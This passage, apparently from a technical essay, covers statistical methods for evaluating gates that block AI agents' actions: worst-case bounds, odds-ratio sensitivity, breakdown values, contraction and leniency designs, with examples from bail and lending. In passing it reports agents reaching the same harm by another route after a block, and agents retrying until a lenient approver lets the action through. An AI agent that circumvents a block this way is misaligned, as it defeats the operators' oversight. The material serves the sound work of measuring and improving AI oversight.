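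Schubert and colleagues simulated this process with 70% of disease cases undetectable from the ECG. A model trained on tested patients had an AUC of 0.38 for untested ones, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Reweighting by the chance of testing given the ECG did not change the AUC. Reweighting by the true chance of testing, which also depended on the clinical signs that doctors saw, raised it to 0.64. Training only on the detectable forms of disease also raised it to 0.64, but the predicted probabilities were less accurate because they left out the other cases.

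Schubert and colleagues found a similar pattern in hospital data. Three models trained on emergency patients who had the invasive test predicted which of them would receive a stent or bypass, with AUCs of 0.74 to 0.77. For untested patients, the same models had AUCs of 0.38 to 0.48 for death or another major cardiac event within 30 days. They also trained models, each for a different diagnosis, on a Chinese dataset of 19,955 ECGs. On the untested emergency patients, the models for three types of heart attack had AUCs of 0.68 to 0.71, while the one for unstable angina had an AUC of 0.31.

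The hospital results fit the explanation but don't rule out others. The outcome for untested patients differed from the one used in training, and cardiac events within 30 days can have causes other than a missed diagnosis. The unstable-angina model also scored 0.40 for these events among tested patients, which is below 0.5, so the difference between tested and untested patients can't explain all of its failure.

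The same reversal can happen with a gate. In the database example, 14% of all requested deletions would cause harm, but only 6.2% of the executed ones did. Suppose the agents also overwrite configuration files. These overwrites cause harm 8% of the time, and the engineer almost never blocks them. A model trained on executed actions would rate the overwrites as riskier than the deletions. If the company then used that model as its gate, the gate would allow more database deletions, including some where the database has no backup.

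Training only on harms predictable from the log might correct the ranking, as it did in the simulation. But the harm count would then omit deletions of databases without backups, which account for 90 of the 94 harmful deletions the engineer blocked.

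## Bounds and sensitivity analysis for block precision

In the database example, the evaluator estimated 16 harmful deletions among the blocked ones instead of 94, because the method assumed that blocked and executed deletions were equally dangerous. An evaluator who doubts that assumption can drop it and calculate the range of values consistent with the log and any remaining assumptions. Economists call this partial identification. Each further assumption narrows the range, so a reader can see how much the answer depends on that assumption.

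### Worst-case bounds

The economist Charles Manski began the formal study of such ranges in 1989. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, derives the simplest one from the identity that Hand and Henley used in their critique of reject inference, which splits the overall harm rate into a part from executed actions and a part from blocked ones. The only unknown in it is $P(Y^*=1 \mid B=1)$, which must lie between 0 and 1. Setting every missing outcome to 0 gives the lower bound, and setting every one to 1 gives the upper bound:

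$$P(Y^*=1 \mid B=0)\,P(B=0) \;\le\; P(Y^*=1) \;\le\; P(Y^*=1 \mid B=0)\,P(B=0) + P(B=1).$$

In the invented example of 90,000 actions, with 900 blocks and 180 executed harms, the same two extremes also give bounds for the other measures:

| Measure | No blocked action harmful | Every blocked action harmful | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall harm rate | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| Recall | 0% | 83% | 60% |
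| False positive rate | 1.0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Block precision | 0% | 100% | 30% |

The range for the overall harm rate is as wide as the share of actions with missing outcomes. The gate blocked 1% of actions, so the range is one percentage point wide, although its upper end is six times its lower end. Precision depends only on the blocked actions, and all of their outcomes are missing, so its range is 0% to 100%.

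These two ranges express the same uncertainty on different scales. In the example, if 9 more of the blocked actions were harmful, the overall harm rate would rise by 0.01 percentage points and precision would rise by 1 percentage point.

An evaluator who scores severity instead of counting harms can use the same method. According to *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026), the width of the range for an average score equals the width of the scale times the share of missing outcomes. If severity runs from 0 to 10 and 1% of actions are blocked, the range for average severity is 0.1 points wide. Financial losses have no natural maximum, so the method gives no upper bound on the average loss unless the evaluator sets a maximum loss.

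Learning the outcomes of some blocked actions narrows the range for precision. Suppose reviewers work out what 300 of the 900 blocked actions would have done and find that 90 would have been harmful. Precision is then at least 10% (90/900), if none of the other 600 would have been harmful, and at most 77% (690/900), if all of them would have been. These bounds hold however the reviewers chose the 300, even if they looked only at blocks that users complained about. Estimating precision as 30% (90/300) would require the 300 to be a random sample.

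### Limiting how dangerous the blocked actions were

One fairly weak assumption is that blocked actions were on average at least as dangerous as executed ones. Statisticians call this a monotone assumption because it fixes only the direction of the difference. In the example, it raises the lower bound on $H$, the number of harmful blocked actions, from 0 to 1.8. The lower bound on precision rises from 0% to 0.2%, and the upper bound stays at 100%. The bounds barely change because the assumption rules out only a gate that does worse than blocking actions at random.

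Assuming that blocked actions are at least as dangerous as executed ones gives a tighter bound when applied within groups of similar actions. In the earlier two-type case, the gate blocked 100 downloads and 60 deletions, while 1% of executed downloads and 25% of executed deletions caused harm. Under this assumption, at least 1 of the blocked downloads and 15 of the blocked deletions would have caused harm, so precision is at least 16/160, or 10%. Ignoring the types gives a lower bound of only 2%.

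The assumption can fail within a group even if it holds overall. Suppose an approver allows any force-push that a user explicitly requested and blocks those the agent started on its own. Users may request force-pushes to important shared branches, while the agent mostly overwrites its own scratch branches. The executed force-pushes would then be more dangerous than the blocked ones.

To get an upper bound, the evaluator also has to limit how much more dangerous the blocked actions were. Write $p_1(x)$ and $p_0(x)$ for the harm rates among blocked and executed actions with recorded features $x$. The evaluator picks two numbers and assumes that

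$$\underline{\Gamma}\,p_0(x) \;\le\; p_1(x) \;\le\; \overline{\Gamma}\,p_0(x).$$

With $\underline{\Gamma}=1$ and $\overline{\Gamma}=2$, between 16 and 32 of the 160 blocked actions in the two-type case were harmful, so precision is between 10% and 20%. Raising the cap to 3 allows a precision of up to 30%. At 4, all 60 blocked deletions could be harmful, so the cap no longer restricts them. Lenders who use parcelling choose a single factor of this kind, but this analysis uses a range because nobody knows the right factor.

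*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) generalizes this idea by limiting the difference $p_1(x) - p_0(x)$ for each kind of case. Limits of zero give the missing-at-random estimate, and the widest possible limits give the worst-case bounds. In between, an evaluator can derive limits from a ratio cap, from random assignment of cases to decision makers, or from a related outcome that exists for everyone, such as default on another loan. For a gate, the related outcome could be a reviewer's grade for both blocked and executed actions, if the grades match actual harm equally often in both groups.

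Rambachan and colleagues use the method to evaluate a predictor, which may flag cases that earlier decision makers let through. The outcomes of those cases are known, so an evaluator can learn more about a proposed gate than about the gate that produced the log, as long as some of the actions the new gate would block have already run. Suppose a company is considering a gate that would block all 100 deletions in the two-type case. Of these, 40 ran and 10 of those caused harm. Without any assumptions about the other 60, the new gate's precision is between 10% and 70%. If those 60 were one to two times as likely to cause harm as the deletions that ran, it is between 25% and 40%.

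Rambachan and colleagues tested the method on 372,346 personal loan applications to Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The bank had funded about a third of them, and 2.0% of the funded borrowers defaulted within five months. The researchers assume that unfunded applicants were at least as likely to default as funded ones with the same recorded features. If unfunded applicants were equally likely to default, a credit score trained on funded loans had an AUC of 0.637. If they were up to 1.5 times as likely, the AUC was between 0.575 and 0.705.

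The cap also affected who would get a loan. Rambachan and colleagues built a more cautious score by assuming that unfunded applicants might be up to twice as likely to default. If the bank funded only the least risky third of applicants, switching to the cautious score would change the decision on 10.1% of all applications.

### The odds-ratio model

Multiplying a harm rate can produce a figure above 100%, as it does for the blocked deletions once the factor exceeds 4. Multiplying the odds avoids this. The odds of an event with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$, so a 25% chance has odds of 1 to 3. The odds-ratio model uses one number, $\varphi$, to relate blocked actions to executed ones:

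$$\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} = \varphi\,\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p_1 = \frac{\varphi\,p_0}{1-p_0+\varphi\,p_0}.$$

Medical statisticians use the odds ratio $\varphi$ for patients who drop out of a clinical trial. *Imputation methods for missing outcome data in meta-analysis of clinical trials* (Higgins, White and Wood, 2008) calls it the informative missingness odds ratio. A value of 1 means the missing patients had the same risk as the observed ones, 0 means none of them had the event, and infinity means all of them did. Smoking cessation trials often assume that everyone who drops out still smokes, which sets the odds ratio for smoking to infinity.

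In the example of 90,000 actions, the executed odds of harm are 180 to 88,920. Different values of $\varphi$ then give the following results:

| Odds ratio $\varphi$ | Harmful among the 900 blocked | Block precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 3.6 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 18 | 2% |
| 100 | 152 | 17% |
| 212 | 270 | 30% |

Getting the true precision in the example requires an odds ratio of about 212, far above the values that medical researchers tend to try. *Ovulation triggers in unassisted reproduction, an old question still unanswered*, a review of fertility trials, uses 0.5 and 2. Its pooled odds ratio for the treatment's effect on pregnancy ranges from 1.04 to 1.47 across the four combinations of these values. Values of 0.5 and 2 may suit patients who leave a trial because they moved house or lost interest, but a gate blocks actions because they look dangerous.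 Using 0.5 and 2 in the example would put precision between 0.1% and 0.4%.

Small values are more reasonable when the log includes the main reasons some actions are dangerous. In the database example, 36% of blocked deletions and 6.2% of executed ones were harmful, an odds ratio of about 8.5. Assuming an odds ratio between 0.5 and 2 gives 8 to 30 harmful deletions among those blocked, well below the true 94. If the log includes backup status, the true odds ratio is 1 within each backup-status group, and the same range gives 62 to 128. An evaluator who uses 0.5 to 2 is therefore assuming that the recorded features account for most of the difference in danger, and can't check that assumption from the log.

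Tests on labeled cases offer some guidance, because the odds ratio can also be calculated from recall $r$ and the false positive rate $f$:

$$\varphi = \frac{r/(1-r)}{f/(1-f)}.$$

In the example, a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 0.70% again give 212. Anthropic's March figures for auto mode, 83% and 0.4%, imply about 1,200. In the tests by Ji and colleagues, where the permitted scope was unclear, the classifier caught 29.7% of the harmful actions it checked and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones, which implies 0.9. Blocked actions on those tasks were slightly less likely to be harmful than executed ones, so even the monotone assumption failed. The range from 0.9 to 1,200 is too wide to determine a value for another company's traffic, but it shows that 2 is not a cautious upper limit.

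Higgins and colleagues recommend using the reasons outcomes are missing. They would count a patient withdrawn from a trial for getting worse as a treatment failure, but might assume a patient who moved away had the same risk as those who stayed. An evaluator can likewise separate blocks caused by a server timeout from those based on an approver's judgment. If half of a gate's blocks were timeouts, and timeouts affected dangerous and harmless actions alike, precision across all blocks could not be much above 50%, even if the approver was right every time.

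### Breakdown values

An evaluator can also start from a claim and find the odds ratio at which it stops being true, known as its breakdown value. Masten and Poirier (2017), in *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers*, trace the idea to a 1995 paper by Horowitz and Manski. Take the claim that at least one block in ten was justified, meaning that precision is at least 10%. For the invented examples, the breakdown values are:

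| Data used | Precision if blocked and executed actions were equally dangerous | Odds ratio at which precision is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 90,000 actions, no features | 0.2% | 55 |
| Database deletions, backup status unknown | 6.2% | 1.7 |
| Database deletions, backup status recorded | 36% | 0.16 |

With backup status recorded, the claim is fairly secure. It fails only if the odds of harm for blocked deletions were less than about a sixth of those for executed deletions with the same backup status. For the 90,000 actions, the claim holds only if the odds of harm were at least 55 times higher among blocked actions than among executed ones, so anyone making it must argue that the gate is that selective.

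An odds ratio of 55 is easier to judge when restated in terms of an unrecorded fact that could explain it. For precision to be 10% in the larger example, blocked actions, if allowed, would have to cause harm about 50 times as often as executed ones. If a single unrecorded yes-or-no fact explains the whole difference, it must be at least 50 times as common among blocked actions as among executed ones, and it must raise the chance of harm at least 50-fold. For example, it could apply to 25% of blocked actions and 0.25% of executed ones, with harm rates of 40% when it applies and 0.1% when it doesn't.

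That would be an extraordinary effect for one missing fact about otherwise similar actions. It's much less surprising when the log includes no features, because the type of command alone could have that effect. Gates rarely block file listings, which agents run constantly, but they often block the deletion of a production table, which is far more likely to do damage.

Rambachan and colleagues report that, among funded loans, the credit score's mean squared error was 0.169 for applicants below the median income and 0.136 for those above it. The score therefore seems less accurate for poorer applicants. The breakdown value for this finding is 1.69, meaning that it holds for all applicants unless the unfunded ones were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as funded ones with the same features.

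Earlier lending data suggest that a ratio of 1.69 is possible. Applicants whom the Spanish lender Monedo refused would have fallen behind on payments about twice as often as those it accepted, and the ratio was 3.6 in Crook and Banasik's stricter simulation. But these figures don't adjust for applicants' recorded features, and adjusting would probably reduce them. Some of the unfunded Australian applicants had also turned down the bank's offer, perhaps for a better one elsewhere. The income finding is therefore plausible but uncertain.

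When two assumptions can fail at once, Masten and Poirier plot the combinations at which a conclusion breaks down as a curve, called a breakdown frontier. For a gate, the second assumption could be that people noticed every harm caused by executed actions. If they noticed only half, the example had 360 such harms, and the odds ratio needed for 10% precision falls from 55 to 27. If they noticed only a quarter, it falls to 14. Checking a random sample of executed actions for unnoticed damage would leave the odds ratio as the only assumption in dispute.

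### Sampling error

The bounds would be just as wide with unlimited data. Manski distinguishes this identification problem from sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows. If the company in the example logged ten times as many actions under the same gate, the 95% confidence interval for the lower bound on the overall harm rate would shrink from 0.17–0.23% to 0.19–0.21%, but the bounds would stay at 0.2% and 1.2%.

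A confidence interval around an imputed estimate covers only sampling error. If the evaluator assumes that blocked and executed actions were equally dangerous, the estimated precision is 0.20%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.17% to 0.23%. The narrow interval makes the estimate look reliable, although the true value is 30%.

Breakdown values also have sampling error, but the log determines them without any assumption about the blocked actions, so Masten and Poirier estimate them with fairly standard methods. With 180 executed harms, the breakdown value of 55 has a 95% interval of about 47 to 64. An evaluator should report this interval with the breakdown value, especially if executed harms are rare.

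### Comparing two rules without knowing the missing outcomes

Worst-case reasoning can sometimes show that one rule is better than another even when the accuracy of both is very uncertain. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study this for decisions about people. They judge a rule by its error rate in each of two groups and by the difference in how often it selects members of each group. They make no assumption about why some outcomes are missing.

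Their main step is to fill in every missing outcome with the prediction of the rule already in use. That rule then makes no mistakes on the cases with missing outcomes, which is the hardest possible test for an alternative. An alternative that still makes fewer mistakes in total would do so whatever the missing outcomes were. Liu and colleagues prove that if the existing rule fails their version of this test, a single alternative lowers the error rate in both groups without widening the gap between them, whatever the missing outcomes were.

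The two-type case shows how this works for a gate, leaving aside the comparison between groups. Suppose the existing rule predicts that every action is harmful, and the alternative predicts that none is. On the 800 executed downloads, the existing rule is wrong 792 times and the alternative 8 times. Counting all 100 blocked downloads as harmful raises the alternative's errors to 108, still far fewer than 792. For deletions, counting all the blocked actions as harmful gives 30 errors for the existing rule and 70 for the alternative. Counting them all as harmless gives 90 for the existing rule and 10 for the alternative, so we can't tell from the log which rule makes fewer errors on deletions.

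This comparison treats a missed harm and a needless block as equally bad, as Liu and colleagues do when they measure accuracy. If a missed harm is 100 times worse, the alternative's 108 errors on downloads count as 10,800, against 792 for the existing rule, and the result for downloads is no longer certain either. Their theorem also requires every kind of case to include both good and bad observed outcomes, so it doesn't apply to actions that a gate always blocks. The paper is theoretical, and its software and applications are still in development.

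### Whether wide bounds are useful

Many researchers find worst-case bounds too wide to use. Manski describes how the statistician William Cochran helped propose a similar approach to missing survey answers in 1954 but later decided that the resulting values were too large to be useful. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) makes the related complaint that worst-case bounds on a treatment's effect often can't show whether the treatment helps or harms. The objection is even stronger for block precision, because the worst-case range is 0% to 100% for every gate, regardless of what its logs contain.

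Manski replies that stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible, which he calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. People who disagree about the assumptions can still agree on the worst-case range, and then see which assumptions narrow it. In the example, precision is 2% with an odds ratio of 10 and 30% with an odds ratio of 212. A company that published either precision figure without the odds ratio would mostly be reporting its own assumption.

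Manski's reply justifies publishing the range, but a company still has to decide whether to keep its gate, and it may not need a precise estimate to do that. Suppose one harm is as bad as 100 needless blocks. If every harm that the gate blocks stays prevented, the gate is worth keeping when more than 1 block in 101 is justified. In the example, that requires an odds ratio of about 5. But earlier blocks led agents to cause 63 of the executed harms. Counting those against the gate raises the required precision to about 8% and the odds ratio to about 42.

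The ratio of 1,200 implied by Anthropic's figures is well above both thresholds, while the 0.9 from Ji and colleagues' tests is below both. A company in this position needs to find out which of those two workloads its traffic resembles, but it doesn't need to know its exact block precision.

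## Testing a stricter rule on the most lenient approver's cases

An evaluator can sometimes compare a proposed gate with the current approvers without estimating or bounding any missing outcomes. If one approver lets nearly everything run, the log has outcomes for many of the actions that a stricter gate would block. The evaluator can remove those actions from that approver's record and count the remaining harms. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al.) introduced this method, called contraction, to compare predictive models with human decision-makers.

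### How contraction works

The method needs a candidate gate that gives every action a risk score, and at least one lenient approver. It has five steps:

1. Find the approver with the highest leniency, meaning the largest share of assigned actions that they let run.
2. Set aside the actions this approver blocked. The method counts them as blocked by the candidate too, so their missing outcomes don't matter.
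3. Rank the approver's executed actions by the candidate's risk score.
4. Remove the riskiest ones until these removals and the approver's own blocks add up to the target number of blocks.
5. Count the harms among the actions that remain.

If the approver received $N_q$ actions and $K_b$ is the set that remains at a target block rate of $b$, the estimated residual harm per proposed action is

$$\hat R(b) = \frac{1}{N_q}\sum_{i \in K_b} Y_i.$$

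In the invented example of 90,000 actions, the lenient approver received 30,000, blocked 150 and let 84 harms through. Suppose the company wants to know how a candidate gate would perform with 300 of those 30,000 actions blocked. The evaluator removes the 150 executed actions that the candidate scores as riskiest. Of these, 40 caused harm, so 44 harms remain.

| Rule | Blocks per 30,000 actions | Harms executed |
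|---|---|---|
| Lenient approver | 150 | 84 |
| Middle approver | 300 | 57 |
| Candidate gate | 300 | 44 |
| Strict approver | 450 | 39 |

The candidate rule blocks as many actions as the middle approver but allows 13 fewer harms. It blocks 150 fewer actions than the strict approver, and its harm count is within 5 of the strict approver's.

This comparison works even if the approvers relied on facts missing from the log. In that case, Liu and colleagues can give only a range for a rule's performance. To get a single value, they assume that outcomes are missing at random and that positivity holds. Contraction needs neither assumption because it uses only observed outcomes, but it can evaluate only rules that block more than the most lenient approver did.

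### Why random assignment matters

The candidate's 44 harms and the middle approver's 57 come from different batches of actions. Comparing them is fair only if the batches were equally dangerous to begin with. In the example, the scheduler ensured this by assigning actions at random. Courts rarely draw lots, but a defendant may appear before whichever judge happens to be on duty that day. Researchers call assignment as good as random if it is unrelated to anything that affects the outcome, including facts nobody recorded. With $J$ for the approver and $U$ for unrecorded facts, this means that

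$$(Y^*, X, U) \text{ is independent of } J.$$

If the company had instead sent most production work to the middle approver, that approver's 57 harms might reflect riskier work, and the candidate might have done no better with the same actions. An evaluator can check whether each approver received a similar mix of commands, tools and teams. A clear imbalance would rule out a simple comparison, but a similar mix doesn't prove that the unrecorded facts were balanced too.

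Comparing the candidate with the lenient approver doesn't require random assignment, because both results come from the same 30,000 actions. A company with only one approver can therefore test a stricter rule. The easiest rule to test is the current classifier with a lower cutoff, since it would block everything the classifier blocks now and also some actions whose outcomes are in the log.

### Bail decisions in New York

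The best-known use of contraction is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Kleinberg and colleagues, which studies bail cases heard in New York City from 2008 to 2013. They trained an algorithm to predict whether a defendant would fail to appear in court, because New York law requires judges to consider only flight risk. The algorithm used information available at the hearing, such as the current charge and criminal history, but not race, ethnicity or gender. The study uses "crime" to mean any of the outcomes it examines, including failure to appear.

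For the contraction test, Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges who heard cases in the same borough and month and on the same day of the week, and so faced similar defendants. They sorted the judges into five groups by leniency. Starting with the people the most lenient group released, they used the algorithm to choose whom to detain next, then compared the results with those of the stricter judges. All figures below are relative to the most lenient group.

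| Group of judges | Increase in detention rate | Judges' reduction in crime | Algorithm's reduction at the same detention rate | Increase in detention rate the algorithm needed to match the judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second most lenient | 6.6 points | 9.9% | 20.1% | 2.8 points |
| Strictest | 22.3 points | 30.7% | 49.8% | 11.2 points |

The stricter judges reduced crime, but many of the additional people they detained were not among those the algorithm rated riskiest. Detaining people in order of predicted risk could match the strictest judges' reduction in crime with about half as many additional detentions.

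The study's headline figures are a reduction in crime of up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people detained, or a reduction in detention of up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. These come from a separate simulation in which the algorithm decides every case and releases some people whom judges had detained. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated those people's missing outcomes from released defendants with similar recorded characteristics. If judges detained people for good reasons that the records omit, the simulation would underestimate the risk of releasing them. The contraction results don't have this weakness, so they are stronger evidence that the algorithm ranked defendants better than judges did, but they can't confirm either headline figure.

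A rule that reduces one kind of harm can increase another, so Kleinberg and colleagues also checked the simulation's results by category of crime. Crime fell in every category, including violent crime, and the algorithm could achieve this while also reducing racial disparities. An evaluator of a gate should likewise check each kind of harm separately. A candidate that leaves 44 harms instead of 57 could still be worse if its 44 include more leaked passwords and fewer lost scratch files.

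Average results can also hide differences between decision-makers. In a later study of 758,027 pretrial decisions in New York City, Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes when predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* presents this as algorithms being 20% more accurate, but the figure is the share of judges who make such mistakes. It is consistent with an algorithm outperforming some judges by a lot and others hardly at all.

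### Simulated judges

Real bail records can't show whether contraction gives the right answer, because the outcomes of detained defendants remain unknown. Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore also tested it on simulated defendants whose outcomes they knew. Riku-Laine's reimplementation of the simulation has 100 judges by default, each with the same number of defendants and a release rate drawn from the range 10% to 90%. Each defendant has one characteristic that both the judges and the model can see, one that only the judges can see, and one that nobody can see.

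The second characteristic corresponds to the missing backup in the database example. Contraction estimated the true failure rates more accurately than methods that used only released defendants or filled in the missing outcomes. It became less accurate when the most lenient judge had fewer cases or a lower release rate, or when that judge and the model agreed less about whom to detain.

Lakkaraju and colleagues also applied contraction to real data from criminal justice, health care and insurance. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) says the bail results show that algorithms can outperform some judges in reducing reoffending. It calls contraction a heuristic and instead analyses formally what differences between decision-makers can reveal about the missing labels. The criticism is reasonable where the candidate would replace the lenient decision-maker,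 because contraction then assumes that the two agree when they may not.

### When the candidate disagrees with the lenient approver

Step 2 counts all 150 of the lenient approver's blocks as blocks by the candidate. On its own, the candidate might allow some of those 150 actions and block other actions instead. For instance, the approver may have blocked a deletion knowing that the database had no backup, while the candidate would treat it as an ordinary deletion.

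The evaluator can check how often this would happen by scoring the 150 blocked actions too. If the candidate would let $m$ of them run, then in the worst case all $m$ cause harm, the $m$ blocks it makes instead stop only harmless actions, and $44 + m$ harms remain. Even then, the candidate beats the middle approver's 57 if $m$ is 12 or less, that is, if it agrees with at least 138 of the 150 blocks. With 40 disagreements it could leave as many as 84 harms, the same number as the lenient approver, so the evaluator would need to know more about the disputed actions.

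A company can avoid this problem by keeping the lenient approver and adding the candidate as a second check on the actions that approver allows. Contraction models this arrangement. The 150 existing blocks stay in place, and the log already contains the outcomes of the 150 actions the candidate would also block, because the lenient approver allowed them.

### Other limits

Contraction can't test a gate more permissive than the most lenient approver. In the example, it can't show what would happen at 100 blocks per 30,000 actions, because at least 50 of the actions the lenient approver blocked would then run. It can show that the strict approver's 450 blocks are more than the company needs, but it can't show that the lenient approver's 150 are too many. It also gives no information about kinds of action that every approver blocks.

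The lenient approver's caseload also has to be large, since harm is rare. The example leaves out chance variation, but in real data a difference between 57 and 44 harms would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly −7 to 33, so the candidate could easily be no better than the middle approver. If the harm rates stayed the same, each approver would need about 70,000 actions before the interval excluded zero. Combining several lenient approvers, as Kleinberg and colleagues did with judges, gives a larger caseload and reduces the risk of picking one approver who seemed lenient only because they happened to receive safer actions.

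With agents, contraction has a further problem because it removes an action from the log but keeps everything the agent did afterwards, which a real block might have changed. In the example, agents caused the same harm another way after 54 of the 270 blocks of harmful actions, or one in five. At that rate, about 8 of the 40 harms that the candidate blocks would happen anyway, so 52 harms would remain instead of 44. To measure this effect, the company would have to run the candidate on real sessions or realistic copies of them.

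Contraction also doesn't give the precision of existing blocks. The lenient and middle approvers' batches each contain 150 potentially harmful actions, so if the candidate leaves 13 fewer harms than the middle approver, it blocks 13 more harmful actions. Its precision is therefore about 4 percentage points higher (13/300). In the example, precision is 35% for the candidate and 31% for the middle approver, but contraction gives only the difference. An evaluator can use differences between approvers to estimate how many blocked actions were harmful, but that takes a separate calculation.

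### What an agent operator needs to record

For every action that reaches an approver, the log should record the decision and who or what made it, including the version and settings if the approver is a model. It should also show how the scheduler chose that approver, and whether engineers can pick their own reviewer or difficult requests go to a senior one. Blocks caused by deny rules and server timeouts should have their own labels, because counting them as an approver's decisions would distort the estimate of that approver's leniency.

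The operator also has to save the information the candidate would need to score each action later. The command may be enough for a simple classifier, but a candidate that checks for backups needs a record of whether one existed at the time. Caper, the gate from Wu and colleagues that first runs each command in a sandbox, would need a snapshot of the files as they were. The operator should test the candidate on actions that weren't in its training data, since a model can score well on outcomes it was trained on.

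Engineers should look for harm equally carefully in every approver's executed actions. All of the candidate rule's remaining harms come from the lenient approver's cases. If engineers check those cases less carefully than the other approvers' cases, the candidate rule will look safer than it is.

Session identifiers and timestamps help the evaluator trace retries. If the scheduler assigns single actions, an agent blocked by the strict approver may retry and reach the lenient one, so harm that followed the strict approver's block is included in the lenient approver's count. Assigning whole sessions prevents this but makes the comparison uneven, because the middle approver's count would include harm that followed its own blocks, while the candidate's would omit harm that followed its additional blocks.

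A company whose only approver is strict would first have to introduce a more lenient one and accept more harm. In the example, the lenient approver let through 45 more harms than the strict one over 30,000 actions. The company could limit the lenient approver to actions it can easily reverse, but the results would then apply only to those actions. Using logs from an earlier, more permissive version of the gate would avoid the additional harm, but to compare the candidate with today's approvers, the evaluator would have to assume that the agents and their tasks haven't changed since.

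## Differences between approvers as a natural experiment

Contraction tests a candidate gate. When actions are randomly assigned to approvers, an evaluator can also estimate how many existing blocks were justified, by comparing the harm that different approvers let through. Economists call this a leniency design and have used it to study judges, patent examiners and doctors.

### Harm among the disputed actions

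The middle approver blocked 150 more actions than the lenient one and let 27 fewer harms through (57 instead of 84). Assume for now that it would also have blocked everything the lenient approver blocked. Then 27 of its 150 additional blocks, or 18%, stopped something harmful. For two approvers with equal caseloads, where $N$ is the number of actions each blocked and $R$ the number of harms each let through, the calculation is

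$$\text{share of additional blocks that were justified} = \frac{R_{\text{lenient}} - R_{\text{stricter}}}{N_{\text{stricter}} - N_{\text{lenient}}}.$$

Going from the middle approver to the strict one adds another 150 blocks and removes 18 harms, so 12% of those blocks were justified.

These percentages apply only to disputed actions, which one approver would block and another would let run. They exclude the 150 actions that even the lenient approver blocked, 44% of which were harmful. But the disputed actions are the ones that matter when a company decides how strict to be. If one harm is again as bad as 100 needless blocks, and we ignore workarounds, a stricter approver is justified when about 1% of disputed actions are harmful.

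Harm is rare, so the estimates are imprecise. The difference of 27 harms has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 50, so between 3% and 33% of the middle approver's additional blocks could have prevented harm. The difference of 18 between the middle and strict approvers has an interval of about −1 to 37, so the evaluator can't rule out that the strict approver's 150 additional blocks prevented no harm. Comparing the lenient and strict approvers gives a more precise estimate because their block rates are further apart. The strict approver made 300 more blocks and prevented 45 more harms, so 15% of those blocks prevented harm, with an interval of about 8% to 22%.

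### Bounds from several caseloads

The evaluator can also use the approvers' records to bound the total number of potentially harmful actions in a batch. Each batch contained at least as many as the harms its approver let through, and at most that number plus the number of actions the approver blocked. Since random assignment gave every batch the same number of potentially harmful actions, the true number must lie within all three ranges.

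| Approver | Fewest potentially harmful actions | Most potentially harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 84 | 84 + 150 = 234 |
| Middle | 57 | 57 + 300 = 357 |
| Strict | 39 | 39 + 450 = 489 |
| All three ranges | 84 | 234 |

Each batch of 30,000 actions contained 84 to 234 potentially harmful ones, so the three together contained 252 to 702. Subtracting the 180 harmful actions that were executed leaves 72 to 522 among the 900 blocked. Block precision is therefore between 8% and 58%, whereas the totals alone allowed anything from 0% to 100%.

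*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* gives a general version of these bounds, calculated separately for each kind of action $x$. With $J$ for the approver,

$$\max_j P(Y=1, B=0 \mid x, J=j) \;\le\; P(Y^*=1 \mid x) \;\le\; \min_j \bigl[P(Y=1, B=0 \mid x, J=j) + P(B=1 \mid x, J=j)\bigr].$$

The paper proves that these bounds are the narrowest the data allow without further assumptions. They hold even if a stricter approver allows some actions that a more lenient one would block.

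In the example, the lenient approver's record determines both ends of the range. A more accurate approver could lower the upper end. If a fourth approver blocked 170 actions and let 54 harms through, its batch and everyone else's could each contain at most 224 potentially harmful actions.

The bounds are most informative about the strict approver, whose precision must be between 10% and 43%. The lenient approver's precision could still be anywhere from 0% to 100%, because no other approver in the example let more actions run.

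Sometimes the ranges don't overlap. Suppose one approver let 84 harms through, so its batch contained at least 84 potentially harmful actions, while another let 50 harms through and blocked 20 actions, so its batch contained at most 70. Unless this is due to chance, the batches weren't equally dangerous or the approvers affected harm in some way other than blocking. Chance matters more with dozens of approvers, because the highest minimum and the lowest maximum will tend to come from batches that happened to be unusual. This makes the resulting range too narrow, so the evaluator should first combine approvers into a few large groups.

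The same paper derives an exact value instead of a range by also assuming that, among actions that look alike in the log, the disputed ones are on average as dangerous as the others. An evaluator who applied this assumption to the example without using any recorded features would extend the 15% harm rate among disputed actions to all actions and conclude that 4,500 of every 30,000 were potentially harmful, although the upper bound is 234. Using recorded features would reduce the error, but approvers mostly disagree about actions that look suspicious, so the disputed actions will usually be more dangerous than average.

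The paper calls this assumption very strong. It tested both approaches on 10,459 approved home loan applications, with ten simulated loan officers who each hid some of the outcomes. Classifiers trained with the bounds were more accurate than those trained with the exact formula, even when the simulation satisfied the formula's assumption. The paper suggests this is because the formula divides by a quantity that is hard to estimate.

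### Extrapolating to an approver who blocks nothing

If a randomly assigned approver blocked nothing, its log would show directly how many proposed actions are harmful. No company is likely to want such an approver, but an evaluator can try to predict what its log would contain from the logs of existing approvers.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, do this for judges in New York City. They wanted to know whether judges release white and Black defendants at different rates when the defendants are equally likely to miss court or be arrested again. For that, they needed the average risk of such misconduct among all defendants of each race, including those whom judges detained. Their data cover 595,186 cases and 268 judges from 2008 to 2013, and the method has three steps:

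1. For each judge and race, calculate the share of defendants released and the share of those released who went on to misconduct. Adjust both for courtroom and time, since assignment is as good as random only among judges who work the same shifts.
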